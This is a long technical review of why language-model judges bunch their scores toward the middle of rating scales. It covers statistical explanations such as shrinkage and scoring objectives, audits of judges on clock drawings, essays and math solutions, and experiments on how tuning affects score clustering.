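A rater model can show that a judge's thresholds are far apart without showing why. For language models there are at least four possible explanations: uncertainty about quality, training that aims at something other than accurate scores, a tendency to write certain digits, and the lack of other answers to compare with. All four can apply to the same judge, but they lead to different predictions, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

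### Shrinkage under uncertainty

A cautious score can be the most accurate one available. Suppose the true quality q of a set of answers has mean μ (mu) and variance σ² (sigma squared). The judge forms a noisy impression x = q + e, where the error e averages zero, has variance τ² (tau squared) and is unrelated to quality. The judge could report x directly, or it could start at the mean and move only part of the way towards x:

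score = μ + w(x − μ)

The score misses the true quality by w·e − (1 − w)(q − μ), so its average squared error is

(1 − w)²σ² + w²τ²

The first term is the error from ignoring real differences between answers, and the second is the error from passing on noise. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight, w = σ² / (σ² + τ²). This weight, called the reliability, is the share of the variation in the impressions that comes from real differences in quality. The best estimate is therefore the prior mean (the average expected before reading the answer) plus the reliability times the observed deviation from that mean. If quality and error are both normally distributed, no other rule has a lower average squared error.

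If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 4/3, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 16/9) = .36. If answers average 3.5, one that looks like a 5 should get 3.5 + .36 × 1.5 = 4.04, and one that looks like a 2 should get 2.96. The judge's impressions have a standard deviation of 5/3, so the standard deviation of the scores it gives is .36 × 5/3 = 0.6, which is 60% of the true spread. The compression slope is .36, and the correlation with the truth is .6.

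| What the judge reports | Weight w | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The raw impression | 1 | 1.78 |
| The same average score for every answer | 0 | 1.00 |
| The shrunken estimate | .36 | 0.64 |

With evidence this poor, even complete collapse onto the average beats reporting the raw impression.

Shrinkage underrates the best answers, and those that deserve a 5 get 4.04 on average in this example. But answers that receive a 4.04 also deserve 4.04 on average, so stretching the scores back out would make them less accurate. Excess shrinkage can be tested by fitting the line in the other direction, to predict the reference score from the judge's score. The slope is 1 if shrinkage is ideal and above 1 if the judge avoids the ends more than its uncertainty warrants. Random error in the reference scores does not bias this slope, although it lowers the compression slope.

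Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea (2000) explained central tendency in human judgments with the theory that people remember each item imperfectly and improve their estimate with what they know about the whole set. *On the Category Adjustment Model* (Duffy and Smith, 2017) describes the 2000 study's three experiments, in which people judged the fatness of computer-drawn fish, the greyness of squares and the length of lines.

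Estimates should be pulled towards the expected average, which may not be the midpoint of the scale. *Reply to Duffy and Smith's (2018) reexamination* (Crawford, 2019) describes an experiment in which two groups reproduced lines from sets with the same range but different averages, 180 and 268 pixels. Each group's estimates leaned towards the average of its own set, which a simple preference for the middle of the range would not produce.

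Psychologists disagree about where people get the average from. When Duffy and Smith repeated the line experiment with 41 participants, they found a pull towards recently seen lines but none towards the running average. Crawford reanalysed the earlier two-group data and found both pulls, with the one towards the running average stronger. A judge that grades each answer in a fresh prompt has no recent answers or running average to draw on, so its expectation must come from its training or the prompt.

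Language models can behave this way when they can see a series of earlier trials. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, such a series and had them estimate lengths, positions, distances and durations. Llama-4 Maverick's estimates of line ratios leaned towards the centre of the range, as people's do. A low slope of estimates against true values could also come from a pull towards any fixed number, so Ma and colleagues checked whether the models relied more on the prior when, for example, the images were blurred. The more accurate models generally did, with some exceptions.

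The closest match in a rating task comes from *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026), in which GPT-5-mini rated workers who had transcribed ten pages of hard-to-read images. The prompt included a worker's result for only one page, along with the average for all workers (42.5%) and the standard deviation (15.5). The model's ratings from 0 to 100 followed the line 20.2 + .525 × signal almost perfectly, where the signal is the percentage correct on that page. This line equals 42.5 + .525 × (signal − 42.5), so the ratings were pulled towards the stated average, not towards 50. It was also very close to the best prediction of the workers' true performance. Human supervisors had a similar slope on average, .573, but individuals varied far more.

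If shrinkage explains why a judge's scores are compressed, the scores should cluster more tightly when answers are harder to assess, and the cluster should move down the scale when the judge has information suggesting that the answers are likely to be weak.

### What the judge was trained to get right

Shrinking scores towards the mean minimises expected squared error, but other measures of accuracy favour other scores. Suppose that, of all the answers that look the same to the judge, 10% deserve a 1, 15% a 2, 20% a 3, 20% a 4 and 35% a 5. The judge would minimise squared error by giving the mean, 3.55, and absolute error by giving the median, 4. It would match the deserved score most often by giving the most common one, 5.

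| Score given | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55 (mean) | 1.85 | 1.20 | 0% |
| 4 (median) | 2.05 | 1.15 | 20% |
| 5 (mode) | 3.95 | 1.45 | 35% |

The mean minimizes squared error, which penalizes large misses disproportionately. The median minimizes absolute error because raising a score moves it closer to every higher value and further from every lower one by the same amount, so the gains and losses balance when half the cases lie on each side. The most common value maximizes exact agreement.

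These targets lead to different kinds of bunching. The mean can reach 5 only if the judge is certain of a 5, so minimizing squared error keeps an uncertain judge away from both ends. The mode can be at an end of the scale, but reporting it can still make scores collapse onto a common value. Suppose 45% of answers deserve a 4 and 20% a 5. The judge will then choose a 5 over a 4 only if an answer's features are more than 2.25 times as common among 5s as among 4s.

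Ordinary next-token training ignores the distance between scores. Its cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the correct score is 5 and two judges each give it a probability of .6, both have a loss of −ln .6 = 0.51. But if one judge puts the remaining .4 on 4 and the other puts it on 1, their expected squared errors are 0.4 and 6.4. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the usual way of training specialist judges in *REAL*. They also object to reinforcement learning that rewards only an exact match, because a 4 gets the same reward as a 1 when the correct score is 5.

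Training that ignores the distance between scores does not by itself cause compression. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so a judge trained this way could have an accurate distribution over scores and lose information only when it outputs the most likely one. An exact-match reward is more damaging because it favours putting all the probability on one score, which leaves less information for a probability-weighted mean to recover. In the example above, a judge that always gives a 5 gets an average reward of .35, while a judge that gives each score as often as answers deserve it gets the sum of the squared shares, .235.

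Training on squared error has a different weakness if developers choose between judges by their correlation with human scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate with the lowest squared error also has the highest possible correlation, and that multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the correlation. A judge whose scores ran only from 3.9 to 4.1 could therefore have the highest possible correlation.

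This explanation applies most directly to models trained on scored examples. A general chat model learned to write scores during its general training, and perhaps nobody outside its developer knows which targets shaped those scores. The explanation can still be tested on such models. If the main problem is that the model outputs only its most probable score, taking the probability-weighted mean of the possible scores should restore much of the missing spread.

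### A habit of number

Some digits may be more probable than others, whatever the judge is grading. The logit that a model computes for each score token would then have two parts, one that depends on the answer and one that is constant for that digit. Suppose the evidence alone would give probabilities of .20, .30 and .50 to scores of 3, 4 and 5. A constant that triples the weight of 4 changes these to about .13, .56 and .31, so the judge gives a 4 to an answer that would otherwise have received a 5.

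Language models also favour certain numbers outside grading. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, found that chat models asked for a random integer almost never chose either end of the range. They usually chose 3 when the range was 1 to 5 and 7 when it was 1 to 10. Related models can favour different numbers, and Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, treat it as an open question how these preferences arise in training. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) applies the idea of number preferences to model judges on four tasks.

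The number habits models show when choosing at random may not carry over to judging. The chat models Ansari tested avoided multiples of ten when choosing at random, while judges scoring out of 100 favour multiples of five. The different favourite scores that Li and colleagues found could come from number habits or from different expectations about how good the answers were.

A better test is to have the judge grade very different kinds of work. A judge with a habit of writing 4 should favour 4 for summaries, essays and computer code, even if the essays are much worse. It should also keep writing 4 when the prompt reverses the scale so that 1 is the best mark, whereas a judge that merely expects good answers would switch to 2.

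### Nothing to compare the answer with

People partly fit their use of a scale to the things they are rating. A teacher marking a pile of essays, for example, soon learns what the best and worst ones look like. A model judge that scores one answer at a time has no other answers to compare it with.

The standard description of how they do so is range-frequency theory, from the psychologist Allen Parducci. As set out by Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, a judgment on a scale from 0 to 1 is

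J = wR + (1 − w)F

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the shrinkage weight above. R is the item's position between the lowest and highest items in the series, and F is its rank as a proportion. People's ratings are a compromise between R and F. With R alone, they would divide the range into equal steps, and with F alone, they would use each part of the scale equally often.

In one of Parducci's experiments, people won small sums of money and rated each win from 1 to 7 for satisfaction. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly sums near the top of the range. The other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups won 14 cents on average, but their average ratings were 4.5 and 3.4. With w = .5, the theory predicts about 4.45 and 3.55.

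Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) applied the theory to ratings of hypothetical students based on their exam scores, a task close to what a model judge does. The table uses five invented answers, most of them similar in true quality, which is measured out of 100. A person rates them as a batch with w = .5, while a model judge rates each one alone on the full range from 0 to 100. Both convert the result to a five-point scale.

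| True quality | 70 | 72 | 74 | 76 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range value R in the batch | 0 | .10 | .20 | .30 | 1 |
| Frequency value F in the batch | 0 | .25 | .50 | .75 | 1 |
| Person's rating | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Isolated judge's rating | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

Rounded to whole points, the judge's scores are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, while the person's are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5. Compared with the person's scores, the judge's look badly compressed. But part of the gap arises because the person stretched their scores to fit the batch, giving the lowest possible mark to an answer worth 70 out of 100. Which set is more useful depends on whether the aim is to choose between these five answers or to say how good they are.

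Hollingworth's students, by contrast, shifted their judgements towards the middle of a series. But they were matching physical sizes. Raters have more freedom to fit labels such as "good" and "outstanding" to the items in front of them, because the meaning of these labels, unlike that of a centimetre, varies between series.

Vague labels affected GPT-5-mini in much the same way. In the transcription study, the model put 56.5% of workers in the middle category of a five-point scale when the labels were phrases such as "Meets Expectations". When Rilke and Sliwka instead defined the five scores as fifths of the workforce, the clustering disappeared. The evidence about each worker was the same in both cases, so shrinkage alone cannot explain the change.

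Rilke and Sliwka also tested whether the model rates differently when it can compare several cases at once. GPT-5-mini rated 2024's S&P 500 chief executives and a set of artificial job applications, either singly or in groups of three or five. Its ratings were more spread out in groups. They were also more accurate for job applications on the vaguely labelled scale, where the average error fell from about 0.75 points for single applications to 0.51 in groups of five.

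A missing comparison set would explain this, but shrinkage could also explain it, because a group can show the judge how widely quality varies, and a larger σ² justifies less shrinkage. The model was told to give the bottom fifth of chief executives a 1, but it did so for only 0.2% of them when rating singly and 0.8% even in groups of five. Rilke and Sliwka suspect that it learned a reluctance to give very low ratings from human writing about leaders, most of which is favourable.

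### Telling the explanations apart

No single test separates all four explanations. For example, shrinkage should make scores bunch more when answers are harder to judge, but so should a number habit, because weaker evidence does less to overcome a constant preference for one digit. Several tests together are more informative. The table gives the results expected if each explanation alone applied to a judge whose scores bunch at 4 out of 5.

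| Change to the grading | Shrinkage | Printing the mode | Number habit | No comparison set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make answers harder to assess | More bunching | More bunching | More bunching | Little change |
| Give good reason to expect weak answers | Bunch moves down | Bunch moves down | Bunch stays at 4 | Little change |
| Reverse the scale | Bunch moves to 2 | Bunch moves to 2 | Bunch stays at 4 | Bunch moves to 2 |
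| Use the probability-weighted mean | Still compressed | Much of the spread returns | Still pulled towards 4 | Still compressed |
| Grade several answers together | Wider only if the group is informative about quality | Little change | Little change | Wider |

### How rounding turns compression into ties

Compression alone does not change how answers rank. If a judge halves every difference between scores, the best answer still has the highest score. But if the judge must also give whole-number scores, answers that differ slightly can receive the same score, which loses part of the ranking.

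Suppose the judge's unrounded scores follow a normal curve centred on 4 out of 5, and anything above 5 counts as a 5. With a standard deviation of 1 point, 38.3% of scores round to 4. The chance that two randomly chosen answers both get a 4 is 0.383², or about 15%. Adding the chances of a tie at each of the other four scores gives a total tie rate of about 30%.

| Standard deviation before rounding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Tied pairs |
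|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% | 6% | 24% | 38% | 31% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 95% | 2% | 91% |

Halving the standard deviation of the scores to 0.5 raises the tie rate to 52%, and halving it again raises it to 91%. Shrinkage can narrow the scores this way even if the judge has no other fault. When true quality has a standard deviation of 1, a reliability of .25 reduces the standard deviation of the scores to 0.5.

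Allowing half points would cut the 52% tie rate to about 27% if the judge used them, but the models in *G-EVAL* mostly did not. The tie rate also depends on where the scores are centred. If the scores with a standard deviation of 0.25 were centred on 4.5 instead of 4, about half would round up and half down, and the tie rate would drop from 91% to 50%. A slightly more lenient judge can therefore produce far fewer ties without being any better at telling answers apart.

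## Audits of the scores that model judges give

Researchers have audited real model judges against several kinds of reference scores, from human ratings to counts of correct entries, and the choice of reference limits what an audit can prove.

### Clock drawings scored from 0 to 5

Clinicians use the Clock Drawing Test to screen for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and the clinician scores it from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate clock). *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* took 597 drawings from a long-running survey of Americans aged 65 and over, 100 for each human score from 1 to 5 and 97 for a score of 0. A judge that matched the human scores would use all six scores about equally often. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored the drawings in spring 2026, using a prompt that described each score.

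GPT-5 came closest to the human scores. It was within one point 92% of the time, about as often as the best of several image models that the researchers had trained on other drawings from the survey (91%). But at both ends of the scale, it scored most drawings one point closer to the middle. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that they had scored 5. The 92% figure counts these one-point errors as agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 5s even more rarely, to only three of the 100 drawings that humans had scored 5.

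GPT-5 might have lacked examples of what a 0 or a 5 looks like, or the medical language in the prompt might have made it cautious. The researchers tested the first idea by adding 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each score, and the second by removing the medical terms.

| GPT-5's prompt | Average error | Within one point | 0s scored correctly | 5s scored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
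| Original | 0.67 | 92% | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 94% | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical terms | 0.82 | 87% | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped, especially at the top of the scale, but GPT-5 still missed nearly half of the 5s and more than half of the 0s. Removing the medical terms made its scoring much worse at the top and barely changed it at the bottom, so medical caution is an unlikely cause. GPT-5's scores also shifted toward the middle on drawings from a separate set of 386 collected in Thailand.

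The study concludes that GPT-5 can detect the differences but avoids extreme scores. Its results support this at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only two of those that deserved a 1. It could therefore tell the two groups apart, but its cut-off, in the signal detection sense, was misplaced, so it gave 0s too rarely.

At the top of the scale, by contrast, GPT-5 gave the highest score, 5, to 22 of the drawings that humans had scored 5 and to 26 of those they had scored 4. Moving the cut-off for a 5 would not fix this, because GPT-5 was no more likely to give a 5 to the drawings that humans had rated higher. Either it failed to detect the qualities that the human scorers used, or its scores reflected different ones. This may be why the examples helped most at the top of the scale.

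The errors matter in practice because the study treats a score of 3 or below as a sign of possible impairment. GPT-5 gave scores above 3 to 81% of the drawings that the human scorers had also scored above 3. The newer GPT-5.4 did so for only 45% of them, Claude 4 Sonnet for 31% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 28%. Screening with any of these last three models would have sent most people with good drawings for further tests.

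### From opinions to countable results

Rilke and Sliwka tested only GPT-5-mini, on three tasks with increasingly reliable references for judging its scores. The first was rating the 2024 performance of S&P 500 chief executives. On a scale with labels such as "Meets Expectations", about 60% of the executives got the middle grade and almost none got the lowest. This looks like central tendency, but nobody knows how many executives deserved each grade.

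The version that defined the five grades as fifths of the group gives firmer evidence, because 20% of the executives belong in each grade by definition. GPT-5-mini put almost none in the bottom grade and only 3.4% in the next one up. The correct average on this scale is 3, but the model's average was 3.57, up from 3.41 with the vague labels. The model was therefore too lenient, and it also rarely used part of the scale. Rating the executives in groups raised the average further.

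For the second task, GPT-5-mini wrote applications for three entry-level jobs at five levels of quality, and a separate copy of the model rated them. When it rated them one at a time with the vague labels, it gave the worst applications mostly 2s and 3s and the second-worst mostly 3s and 4s, but it rated the good ones more accurately. Across all group sizes, ratings rose by 0.73 points per level of quality with the vague labels and by 0.82 with the grades defined as fifths. Grouping lowered the average rating this time. In groups of five, with the grades defined as fifths, the model put about 20% of the applications in each grade.

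The reference scores here are the levels GPT-5-mini was told to write at, which may differ from the levels it achieved. If it cannot write a truly bad application, a judge that gives its worst attempts a 2 could be right.

The third task was the transcription study, where the workers' true results can be counted. The model shrank its ratings by almost exactly the right amount. Human supervisors rated workers 9.7 points higher out of 100 when they knew the rating would set the worker's bonus, but GPT-5-mini's ratings did not change when it had the same information. The model's ratings were also closer than the supervisors' to the workers' true results, by about 9 points without a bonus and 13 with one.

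The same model almost never gave executives the bottom grade, but its grading of transcribers was close to ideal. The transcription prompt included measured results and defined each point on the scale, while the executive prompt included only a name, a company and a year.

In mathematics, judges' scores can be checked against whether each solution is correct. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* used nine model-written solutions per problem, four correct and five wrong. The two Qwen3 judges whose scores clustered near 10 therefore gave high marks to many wrong solutions. The study measured how often each judge scored a correct solution above a wrong one, counting ties as half.

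| Judge | How it used the scale from 1 to 10 | Correct solution scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Broadly | 71.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Broadly | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Piled up near 10, the most extreme | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | Piled up near 10 | 65.8% |

The judge whose scores clustered most ranked solutions about as well as the two that spread their scores. A likely reason is that each judge scored every solution 64 times and the researchers compared the results over all the runs. A solution that gets a 10 in 60 runs then ranks above one that gets a 10 in 50 runs, though the two would often tie in a single run.

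### How a perfect judge can look compressed

Sorting answers by their human scores, as the clock-drawing audit did, can make even a perfect judge look compressed. Suppose twelve essays have true scores of 2, 3 and 4, with four essays at each score. A human rater makes small errors, so that in each group of four, one essay gets a point too little, two get the right score and one gets a point too much. The judge gives every essay its true score. Sorting the essays by the human score produces this table:

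| Human score | True scores of these essays | Perfect judge's average | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 | +0.33 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.00 | −1.00 |

None of the essays deserves a 1 or a 5. The one with a human score of 5 deserves a 4 and gained a point through random error. Compared with the human scores, the judge therefore seems to overrate the worst essay and underrate the best one by a full point each. The compression slope, calculated as before, is 8/14 = 0.57, even though the judge does not compress its scores. This is regression to the mean, and it appears whenever researchers form groups using scores that contain error.

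A second human rater can solve the problem if the two raters' errors are unrelated. Researchers sort the essays by the first rater's scores, then compare the judge's scores with the second rater's. If an essay deserves a 4 and the first rater gave it a 5, the second rater will give it a 4 on average, as a perfect judge would, so the apparent error disappears. A judge that compresses its scores would still score the essay lower than the second rater does.

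The clock-drawing audit did not use a second set of human scores, so regression to the mean probably explains part of its result. The image models are a rough control, because the researchers compared them with the same human scores. Errors towards the middle made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of those from the best image model. The difference is statistically significant, but GPT-5's slope was only 0.049 lower than that model's. Much of the shift towards the middle at the ends of the scale may therefore have nothing to do with language models.

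### Twelve judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli encountered the same problem in a much larger audit in August 2026 and had the data to check for it. The audit used 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, each with a human score from 0 to 1000, and 1,400 English essays from four sets in the public ASAP collection, each scored by two trained raters. The twelve judges were six Claude models, three Amazon Nova models, two Llama models and Qwen3-32B. Each judge scored the essays at least three times, except that Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable before it could score the English ones.

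The judges differed most in severity. On the ENEM essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. Yet every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56, so one could not predict a judge's severity from its correlation.

Updating a judge can change its severity too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did.

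On the English essays, the average scores of the most and least severe judges were 15% to 33% of the scale apart, depending on the essay set, while those of the two human raters were at most 1% apart. Eleven judges will naturally cover a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the judges' order of severity stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but changed much more in English.

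The ENEM scores also seemed to show severe compression. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. But the essays were sorted into fifths by a single human score each, as in the example with twelve essays, so Sunkavalli treats the two numbers as upper limits.

The English essays had scores from two raters, so Sunkavalli could sort them by the first rater's scores and measure how the gap between the judges and the second rater changed from the weaker essays to the stronger ones. A negative change means the judges' scores are compressed. The table gives the median change across the eleven judges, as a percentage of the scale, and their median severity.

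| Essay set | Change from weak to strong essays | Result | Judges' scores compared with the human raters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14% | Compression in all 11 judges | −24% |
| 2 | No consistent change | No compression | −13% |
| 7 | −27% | Compression in all 11 judges | −31% |
| 8 | +8% | The reverse of compression | −7% |

The judges compressed their scores on two of the four sets, did not compress them on a third, and showed the reverse pattern on the fourth, a set of long narratives. The same judges scored all four sets, so compression cannot be a fixed property of these models.

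The last column suggests a floor effect as one possible cause. Compression was strongest where the judges were most severe, and it reversed where they were least severe. A severe judge can take several points off a strong essay, but a weak essay is already near the bottom of the scale and has few points left to lose. Four sets are too few to confirm this, and the sets also differ in topic, length and scale.

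The check removes the effect of errors in the human scores, but it cannot show whether the remaining compression is a mistake. A judge that reads essays imperfectly and shrinks its scores by the ideal amount would also fail the check.

### Comparing judges with a second human rater

Even careful human raters disagree, so it helps to know how well another person would match the same reference scores.

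Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, checked each human rater against the average of the other raters and compared the result with judges they ran in September 2026.

Rao and Callison-Burch's audit covered 5,003 judgments from seven public benchmarks. They compared three fast, cheap language model judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a "decision model" from the company TypeSafe. Jev gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

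The judges differed most from human raters on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by people learning English. The raters put 36.3% of their judgments in the top two levels, while none of the judges put more than 4.2% there. The judges matched the reference level exactly in 13% to 30% of cases, compared with 51.4% for a human rater checked against the others. This pattern reflects severity as much as compression, and the severity extended beyond ELLIPSE. On six of the seven sets with graded levels, the three language models and Jev all gave lower scores than the raters on average.

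Scores that were too low did not always come with lower agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch also measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts near misses as partial agreement. On ELLIPSE, the three language models and Jev averaged .18 against the reference scores, while the human raters reached .50. But on four of the other five sets with several raters, the judges' average was higher than the human raters'.

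The language models still gave scores that were too low on the same six sets when Rao and Callison-Burch asked them for more reasoning, had them read the whole rubric at once, or replaced them with more expensive models from the same companies.

The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges never saw. For example, they may have shared an idea of how good a learner's grammar must be for the top level, while a model takes "native-like" literally. Rao and Callison-Burch could not distinguish this from a plain reluctance to give top marks. They suggest adding sample essays for each level, much as the clock-drawing researchers did with drawings.

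Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, did much better. It was released in October 2026 and is a version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B trained further on about 626,000 examples. When its score was the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities and rounded, it matched the ELLIPSE score 51.0% of the time, about as often as the human raters. When its score was the most probable level, it matched 47.1% of the time but still put only 10.7% of its judgments in the top two levels. Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for its success on ELLIPSE, and these public essays may have been in any of the judges' training data.

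### Judges that do use the scale

Other audits found little sign of collapse. Cong and colleagues had 17 small open models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The models as a group and the human raters both used all five scores, but in different proportions. This shows that small models can use the ends of the scale, but it is a weak test of any one judge, because a group can use the whole scale even if some of its members always give a 4.

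Bellibatlu and colleagues provide stronger evidence against complete collapse. They tested 25 judges on 880 items. For 250 of the items, the judges scored a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 under each of two differently worded instructions. The judges gave the same score under both instructions for only 56% to 89% of the summaries, whereas a judge that always gave the same score would have done so for all of them.

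Most disagreements were by a single point, and the median quadratic-weighted kappa was .82. This suggests that most judges were responding to differences between the summaries. When choosing between two answers, the judges typically picked the first answer about half the time, so they did not collapse onto one letter either.

Some judges exaggerate differences. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) studied models that tidy up decompiled code, which is hard-to-read source code reconstructed from a finished program. The judge and a human rater mostly agreed that the tidied code was better, but the judge's scores showed an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human's did. The comparison used only one human rater and 20 pairs, and nearly all of the disagreement was about how bad the untidied code was.

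Claude Haiku 4.5's scoring can depend heavily on the task. On the Thai bar exam essays, almost all of its marks were one of two values. In Sunkavalli's audit, it scored the ENEM essays 137 points below the human average and was, on average, the harshest judge of the English essays.

But Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found the same model slightly lenient. Zhu built short science answers by including or leaving out specific facts, so each answer's correct score was known, and had the model check each answer against a list of ten facts. Across the 180 answers with usable output, the model's totals correlated .92 with the correct ones and were 0.46 points too high on average. It marked 10.4% of the missing facts as present and 0.1% of the present facts as missing.

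With the checklist, the model made ten yes-or-no decisions instead of choosing one number for the whole answer, and the total was the number of yes decisions. The task was also easier because a fact is either in the answer or not. These results therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the format.

### Why a collapsed judge can look reliable

Several common checks give high marks to judges whose scores have collapsed. Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark mainly measures how often a judge gives the same verdict when the instruction is reworded. A judge that gives every summary a 4 gets a perfect 1.0, even if every summary deserves a 2. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the correct answer in each pair always came first, so a judge that always chose the first answer looked perfectly consistent and perfectly accurate. The current version shows each pair in both orders,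 which brings that judge's accuracy down to 50%.

One partial solution is to correct for chance, as Bellibatlu and colleagues also do. Cohen's kappa, the basic version of the statistic used above, is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a judge gives a 4 to everything under both wordings, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 1, because two raters who only give 4s cannot disagree. Kappa is then 0/0, which is undefined. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes fields, recommends treating an undefined result as a warning. Identical scores may come from a fixed response or a ceiling effect, so evaluators should revise that part of the rubric and not count the agreement as perfect reliability.

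Repeating a judgment is no safer a way to check it. In Sunkavalli's audit, nine of the twelve judges were consistent enough after a single run to meet a common reliability standard. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave scores that were 189 points too low.

Other reliability statistics depend heavily on the answers being scored. Zhu computed KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. KR-20 was .5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and .5231 for the correct verdicts, so a flawless judge would have looked about as unreliable. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, KR-20 ranged from .01 when the answers were all of similar quality to .68 when they varied widely. A low KR-20, like a narrow spread of scores, may only mean that the answers were alike.

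Even when judges are measured by accuracy, one that ignores the text can outscore one that reads it. On the coherence task, always answering 4 would match the human score 34.8% of the time, while the most accurate of the 25 real judges matched it 45.2% of the time. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies in Rao and Callison-Burch's audit, a rule that gave constant scores was right 60.0% of the time, compared with between 39.2% and 54.6% for the three cheap language models.

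## Experiments on the causes of collapse

Audits can show that a judge's scores are compressed but rarely why, because the judges they compare differ in size, training and developer at once. Some researchers have instead changed one thing at a time, such as the model's training or the numbers on the scale, and had the judge score the same answers.

### Judges before and after tuning

A newly trained language model can only continue text. Its developer then usually tunes it in two stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests with good responses, and preference tuning trains it to write responses that people prefer. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) suspected that tuning makes scores cluster. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, they compared Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B before and after tuning.

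The models scored translations for seven language pairs, grammar corrections from three data sets, and the difficulty of words in nine languages, all from 0 to 9. Each model scored each item ten times, and the average was its final score. The tuned models' scores for translations and grammar corrections clustered around 8. Their score distributions had much the same shape for most language pairs, although the human scores for those pairs had quite different distributions.

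Sato and colleagues measured the clustering with kurtosis, which is high when most scores are nearly identical and a few are far from the rest. The calculation raises each score's distance from the mean, in standard deviations, to the fourth power, averages the results and subtracts 3, so that a normal curve gets 0. If a judge gives 98 of 100 answers an 8, one a 7 and one a 9, the variance and the average fourth power of the distances in points are both 0.02, so the kurtosis is 0.02 / 0.02² − 3 = 47. The table shows the results for English-to-German translations, where the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48.

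| Model | Kurtosis before tuning | Kurtosis after | Correlation with human scores before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.27 | 128.17 | .33 | .08 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 52.92 | .11 | .20 |
| Llama 3 | 2.53 | 21.05 | .33 | .35 |
| Qwen2 | 0.53 | 4.21 | .33 | .38 |

(One of the study's own tables gives Qwen2 the same 21.05 as Llama 3, but two others give 4.21.)

English-to-German is the most extreme case. Tuning raised kurtosis in all 12 comparisons on grammar and 30 of 36 on word difficulty, but only 15 of 28 on translation. In translation, kurtosis rose on all seven language pairs for Gemma and five for Mistral, but only two for Llama 3 and one for Qwen2. So tuning often increases clustering, but not for every model on every task.

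Kurtosis also misses some kinds of collapse. A judge that gives half the answers a 3 and the other half an 8 has a kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. This measure would not have detected the two clusters of marks that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave for the Thai bar exam.

### Were the untuned models judging at all?

The untuned models may have spread their scores widely because they were close to guessing. Sato and colleagues raise this possibility, and averaging ten scores makes it harder to dismiss. If a model picked ten digits at random for each translation, the averages would form almost a normal curve, with a kurtosis of about −0.1. Many of the untuned models' kurtosis values are close to that. Untuned Mistral's scores for English-to-Chinese translations correlated only .04 with the human scores, so their wide spread contained almost no information about translation quality.

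Untuned Qwen2's scores for Romanian-to-English were clearly better than chance, with a correlation of .74. But tuning did not make these scores cluster. Their kurtosis fell from 0.10 to −0.84, and their correlation rose slightly, to .78.

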